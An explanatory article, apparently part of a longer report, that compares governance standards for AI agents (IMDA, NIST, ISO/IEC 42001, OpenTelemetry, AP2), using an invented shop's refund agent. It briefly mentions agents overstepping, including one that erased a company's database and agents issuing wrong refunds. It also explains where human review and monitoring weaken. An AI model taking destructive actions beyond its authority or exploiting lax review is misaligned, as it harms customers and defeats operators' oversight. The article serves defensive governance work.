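IMDA advises companies to restrict what an agent can reach before they decide how to supervise it. The agent should get only the tools and data its task requires, follow a set procedure where one exists, and run where staff can take it offline. IMDA prefers limits enforced by other software over instructions in a prompt. The invented shop's refund agent could then read orders and refund the original card, but would have no tool for changing prices or paying a new account.

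IMDA also says each agent should have its own identity, a person or department responsible for it, and an entry in a central register. Its rule of thumb is that nobody should be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. Amazon's coding agent Kiro reportedly had its operator's permissions in the disputed December outage, so it would have met this rule. Under the stricter advice to grant only the access a task needs, Kiro would probably have had fewer permissions.

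One of IMDA's case studies shows how a company can turn this advice into thresholds. Dayos, a Singapore automation company, scored each type of internal IT request on how bad an error would be, whether staff could undo it and whether a person could realistically review it. The agent handles about 60% of requests, including password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a selection biweekly. For another 30%, it proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. People handle the remaining 10%, such as security changes.

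Dayos considers everything in the first group reversible, which seems optimistic. Staff can cancel a password reset, but if the agent reset the password for an impostor, nobody could undo what the impostor had already read. The agent asks the user to confirm its proposal, but that wouldn't help if the user were the impostor. Dayos sells the platform and supplied this description itself, as the other companies in the framework did.

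### Four reasons to ask a person

IMDA suggests four kinds of checkpoint at which a person may need to approve an action. The table quotes IMDA's headings and applies them to the refund agent.

| IMDA's criterion | At the refund desk |
|---|---|
| "High-stakes actions and decisions" | A claim that a faulty blender injured someone, since the shop could be liable |
| "Irreversible actions" | Every refund, and every email to a customer |
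| "Outlier or atypical behaviour" | A tenth refund to one customer, or an attempt to open staff records |
| "User-defined" | A lower limit that a supervisor sets for busy days |

The second criterion is much broader than it looks, because IMDA's examples of irreversible actions include "sending communications, making payments". If the shop applied it literally, an employee would have to approve every $5 refund and every reply. But IMDA also describes agents that need approval only for payments "above a predefined amount", and it accepts that people can't continuously oversee everything an agent does at scale. The shop could therefore keep its $100 threshold, though the framework includes no method for judging whether $100 is better than $500.

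Emails are the harder case, because a shop that reviewed every reply would gain little from having an agent. It could instead hold for review only the replies that state a policy its help pages don't contain.

IMDA also warns that agents with different goals can conflict, and gives refunds as an example. A customer service agent may offer refunds to settle complaints quickly, while a second agent blocks those above a certain amount. The shop has then promised a refund it hasn't paid, and after *Moffatt v. Air Canada* it might have to honour that promise. The first agent needs to check the limit before it replies.

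An approval request should be short and make the risk clear. For high-risk actions, the company can also require a written reason. Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy explains complex commands in plain language, including their side effects. However, a user's approval of a command can remain valid permanently for that project or command, unless the software flags a later use as suspicious.

### Testing the reviewers

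IMDA recognises that reviewers can start approving requests out of habit, and it asks companies to audit how well they work. It suggests tracking how long reviewers take and how often they reject or change an action (the override rate). A low override rate or a short response time may mean that reviewers are approving requests without reading them.

The override rate is hard to interpret alone because the agent's requests may be good, and the same is true of Claude Code's 97% approval rate. Response times provide more evidence. If the shop's supervisor spends 40 seconds on each refund in March and four seconds in June, and the claims are no simpler, she has probably stopped looking at the photos.

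The shop would learn more by planting refund requests it knows to be wrong, as Anthropic did with dangerous commands. Suppose it mixes 20 of them into a month's queue and the supervisor rejects 12. She caught 60%, but with so few cases her true rate could be anywhere from about 40% to 80%. The shop would also have to block any planted refund she approved.

IMDA gives similar advice on OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform. It says companies should attempt forbidden actions before deploying the platform, to check that the restrictions and human approvals work. Repeating the test every few months would also show whether reviewers had become less attentive.

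IMDA also recommends testing the agent itself by running the same inputs several times to see whether the results stay consistent, which is what pass^k measures. It is preparing guidelines on testing agents, according to *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, a statement from Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI.

### Logs and shutdown in Singapore's framework

IMDA recommends recording the agent's exchanges with users, its use of tools and the model's reasoning, starting with high-risk actions such as payments. Nobody should be able to delete the record of a failure. The framework does not list required fields or set a retention period, whereas the EU AI Act sets one of six months.

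Companies should set alerts in advance and decide what each one triggers. A minor alert can wait for a scheduled review, while a serious one may halt the agent until a person assesses the problem. For a catastrophic failure, IMDA suggests considering terminating the agent and using a fallback. One of its sample alerts flags too many repeated tool calls within a set time, which could have caught the invented shop's run of $60 refunds. But IMDA sets no maximum time for detecting a fault or stopping the agent.

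If the people who approve actions can't be reached, the agent should not act. This works for refunds, because the customer only has to wait, but less well for a café's food order, because the display case would be left empty. The café would need a fallback, such as repeating last week's order.

IMDA also suggests using agents to monitor other agents, which worked poorly in the shop at Anthropic's office. It advises companies to make sure employees can still do critical work by hand. The staff at Andon Labs' shop, Andon Market, could not do this when Luna was offline.

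### What NIST has published and what it plans

NIST, the US standards agency, has focused on how to identify an agent and decide what it may access. By early December 2026, it had published principles and advice, but not its planned practical guide.

| Date | Work | Status |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | AI Agent Standards Initiative | Programme launched |
| February 2026 | Concept paper on agents' identity and authorisation | Draft for comment |
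| August 2026 | Account of common security mistakes | Blog post |
| September 2026 | Guidelines on protecting access tokens | Final |
| October 2026 | Ten tenets for managing agents' identities | Blog post |
| October 2026 | Ten practices for incidents in AI training and evaluation | Voluntary guidance |
| No date given | Demonstrations and a practice guide | Planned |

The initiative covers identity, security and the ability of different agents to work together, according to SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026). The law firm Pillsbury reports that NIST also planned sessions to hear from finance, health care and education, a list that does not include retail.

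The concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to show how companies can apply existing identity standards to agents. One reason for the project is that many agents log in as the person they work for. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops login standards, told NIST that such an agent's actions look identical to the person's in every audit log. If the refund agent used the login of M. Osei, the shift supervisor in the sample log entry, the payment system would record Osei as the sender of every refund, including those nobody had reviewed.

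The August post also criticised long-lived passwords and keys, overly broad access and overuse of human approval. @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*, a Japanese news report, explains NIST's concern that people who see too many requests will approve them by reflex. NIST pointed to an alternative in which a person approves a "flight plan" beforehand and software stops the agent if it leaves it. Walmart's purchasing team does much the same when it sets a range of terms for Pactum's software, and a mistake in a flight plan would be as dangerous as one in that range.

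*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) sets out ten principles. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, they require every agent to have an identity that is separate from its user's and traceable to whoever launched it. Access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, people should be involved when the stakes are higher, and the agent should be unable to alter the record of its actions.

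Temporary access can make a stop mechanism more dependable. Suppose the refund agent's permission to pay lasts 15 minutes, and software renews it only if no alarm is active. If an alarm goes off during a run of wrong refunds at $60 a minute and the supervisor is at lunch, the shop loses at most another:

*15 × $60 = $900*

A permission with an expiry time lapses without anyone having to revoke it. The software that issues such permissions also has to protect them, since a thief could use one until it expired. On 15 September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines for protecting these tokens, the digital passes that programs present to gain access. The guidelines aren't limited to agents.

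The incident practices come closest to instructions for stopping an agent. NIST wrote them with the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, and they include shutting down unwanted behaviour and confirming containment before agents resume, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. But they are meant for developers of the most advanced models to use during training and evaluation. A retailer could borrow the steps but would have to add its own, such as checking for duplicate refunds before restarting an agent.

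NIST acknowledges that existing technology doesn't fully meet all ten of its tenets. Its planned guide will describe working examples built with commercial products, which should make it more useful to a shop than the principles. Readers searching for the project will find "SI" agents in its title, because a presidential order of September 2026 requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

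### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to govern its AI. Before certifying a company, an outside auditor checks, among other things, that it assesses the risks of its AI systems, assigns people to manage them, audits itself and corrects problems. The auditor does not certify that a particular agent behaves correctly.

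The invented shop could gain the certificate with a refund threshold of $100 or $1,000, as long as it had assessed the risk and followed its own procedures. It could then lose money because of a misread returns policy without having breached the standard. Knight Capital's signed certificate did not guarantee that its limit worked, either.

A buyer can still learn from the certificate that somebody at the provider is responsible for handling failures. The buyer should read the certificate's stated scope, because a company may certify one part of its business and leave out the product the buyer wants. The buyer also needs test results for the agent itself.

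### A common format for an agent's steps

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that provides common formats and tools for recording what software does. IMDA names it as a standard that companies can use to trace agents. A trace is the record of one request, divided into "spans" that each cover one step. Each span includes the step's start and end times and details such as the tool's name. OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI define shared names for steps such as calling a model or running a tool.

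For the $140 refund, the trace might contain a span for the whole run and, within it, spans for looking up the order, reading the returns policy, calling the model and requesting the payment. The payment system could add its own span under the same trace number. The record of the outcome would then come from the system that moved the money, and an investigator could find every step with one search. The shop could also switch to another provider's agent and keep its monitoring software, if the new agent and the software both used the conventions.

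A trace may need changes before it makes a good audit log. Developers use traces mainly to find faults, so many companies keep only a sample and delete it after a few weeks, whereas an audit log has to record every payment. The shop would probably also have to add its own fields for the rule the agent applied and the person who approved the refund.

### Following one purchase under a signed mandate

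A payment mandate is a digitally signed statement of what an agent may buy or pay. Software can check the signature to confirm who signed the mandate and that nobody has changed it since.

In IMDA's framework, Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, describes a similar arrangement for its payroll. Each month, the head of human resources signs a credential that defines which employee records the agent may use, the limits on expense claims and the most it may transfer in total. Secure hardware checks and logs every action, and blocks any that the credential doesn't allow. A ceiling on the total would not catch every mistake. If salaries come to $200,000 and the ceiling is $210,000, the agent could overpay one employee by $10,000 without exceeding it.

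Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, applies signed mandates to shopping. Google announced it in September 2025 and describes it as an open standard, in a statement that Computer Weekly quotes. Suppose a buyer at the invented shop needs 40 barcode scanners and will pay up to $60 for each. Under AP2 as Google first described it, the purchase would go roughly like this:

1. The buyer signs an "intent mandate" that allows the agent to spend up to $2,400 on 40 scanners by Friday.
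2. The agent finds a merchant that sells them for $55 each. The merchant prepares and signs a cart listing the exact items and the total of $2,200.
3. The cart is within the mandate, so the agent can complete the purchase without asking again. If the total were $2,600, the buyer would have to approve it.
4. The bank and card network receive a "payment mandate", which tells them that an agent was involved and whether the buyer was present.
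5. The merchant keeps the signed documents with its record of the order.

The $2,400 is a review threshold that the buyer sets before the agent starts, and other companies can check it. The mandate is also evidence afterwards. The merchant could show it if the buyer denied having ordered anything, but could not produce a signature for $2,600 if it had charged that amount.

The mandate is less helpful if the agent buys scanners that don't work with the shop's tills. If the buyer wrote only "barcode scanners", the mandate proves that the purchase was within her instructions. She could avoid this by naming compatible models, but that takes longer and leaves the agent less to do. The software also has to record that the agent has used the mandate, or the agent could place the same $2,200 order twice.

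IMDA recommends standard protocols for agents that handle payments, but it lists several competing ones, including protocols from OpenAI, Alipay and Google. A merchant may have to support more than one, and a buyer's signed limit is useful only if the merchant's software can read it.

### What card rules cover

Legal protection against fraudulent purchases by agents currently comes from credit card rules, the payments lawyer Judie Rinearson told a conference covered in Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. US law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use of a credit card to $50, and Visa and Mastercard generally waive that amount, except on some commercial cards.

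An agent's mistake differs from fraud because the buyer gave the agent permission to use the card. The bank could well treat the wrong scanners as an authorised purchase. She could dispute scanners that never arrived or didn't match their description, but these arrived and matched it, so she would depend on the merchant's returns policy.

A mandate would help most when the agent exceeded its limit, because the bank could compare the amount paid with the limit. Rinearson welcomes the industry's work on such evidence but expects long-term trust to require regulation. The law on delegation offers some guidance, though courts and legislators developed it for human representatives such as estate agents.

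### The standards side by side

| Standard | Whom it addresses | Binding? | Approval | Logs | Stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDA's framework | Companies that deploy agents | No | Four kinds of checkpoint, without amounts | Records of each step that nobody can delete | Halt on serious alerts, without a time limit |
| NIST's ten tenets | Organisations with agents, and standards bodies | No | A person when the stakes rise | A record the agent can't alter | Temporary, revocable access |
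| NIST's incident practices, with the NSA and CISA | Developers of the most advanced models | No | Confirm containment before agents resume | Watch for unexpected activity | Shut down unwanted behaviour |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Organisations that develop or use AI | Only if a contract or customer requires it | The company sets its own rules | The company decides what to record | The company sets its own procedure |
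| OpenTelemetry's conventions | Software developers | No | No threshold | Shared names for an agent's steps | No stop mechanism |
| AP2 | Merchants, payment companies and makers of agents | Only on those that adopt it | The user's signed limit | Signed mandate, cart and payment | The mandate expires, but completed payments stand |

A company could combine several of these. The refund agent might follow IMDA's advice on checkpoints, use temporary permissions as NIST recommends and record its steps in OpenTelemetry's format. The shop would still have to choose the amounts and decide how quickly someone must respond to an alarm.

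The available numbers measure interest in these documents better than adoption. About 60 companies commented on Singapore's framework, and NIST received around 650 responses to its concept paper. Some companies that comment on a standard may not follow it, and others may follow it without reporting that they do. IMDA's case studies show that some companies use the kinds of control it recommends, but the companies wrote about their own successes, and IMDA was looking for good examples.

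### Who pays when a standard is voluntary

Flexible standards have the advantage of speed. IMDA revised its framework within four months, adding warnings about interacting agents and advice on measuring reviewers' response times, while the EU's high-risk duties won't start to apply until December 2027. Current products also couldn't comply with a law that required everything in NIST's tenets. SmartCitiesWorld says Singapore's approach aims to put guardrails in place while leaving room for innovation.

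But a voluntary standard works only if the company wants the control, and that depends on who loses money from the agent's mistakes. Suppose the invented shop could review its agent's refund decisions for $20,000 a year. If the review prevented $30,000 of refunds that the shop didn't owe, the shop would save $10,000 overall, so it would have a reason to do the review even without a law. If the review instead found $30,000 of refunds that the agent had wrongly refused, the shop would pay $50,000 in total for the review and the refunds. The second review is just as accurate, but the shop has a financial reason to skip it unless it expects unhappy customers to leave.

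The rental firms that lost their bookings when an agent erased PocketOS's database were its customers, and they could not have made it follow a voluntary standard, except perhaps through a contract. In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) argues that NIST's playbook leaves victims "dangerously exposed". IMDA recommends giving users a person to contact if an agent malfunctions or they disagree with its decision, but its framework gives them no right to compensation.

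Voluntary standards can gain some legal force indirectly. A large customer can write them into a contract. In a case like *Moffatt*, which depended on whether Air Canada had taken reasonable care, a customer might cite IMDA's framework as evidence of what a careful company does. Contracts mainly help customers with enough bargaining power to demand these terms, and lawsuits mainly help people who have already suffered a loss.

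A mixed approach would make a few duties binding, such as keeping a usable log and being able to suspend the agent, while leaving the amounts and technical formats flexible. The trading rules already work partly this way, since US brokers must have limits but set many of the amounts themselves.

### Agents in use before the standards

NIST's August post is a rare comment by a standards agency on whether companies are deploying agents before standards are ready. It found early users "prioritizing feature development and immediate value over security", according to Biometric Update's *NIST, European telcos converge on identity as foundation for agentic AI*. NIST based this on practices it had seen rather than a count of companies. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity work, said standards are normally "in a much more mature place" when the agency starts such a project.

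Some organisations have limited what early agents can do until stronger controls are ready. The drug company MSD is building software that enforces its rules while agents run, and plans to have it in place before allowing the highest levels of autonomy. GovTech, which develops digital services for Singapore's government, gave its own staff coding agents in October 2025, before it had the central logging it wanted for wider use. It limited those agents to low-risk systems and blocked connections to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common way of linking agents to other software. GovTech set up the logging during that first phase, then began extending the agents to other government agencies.
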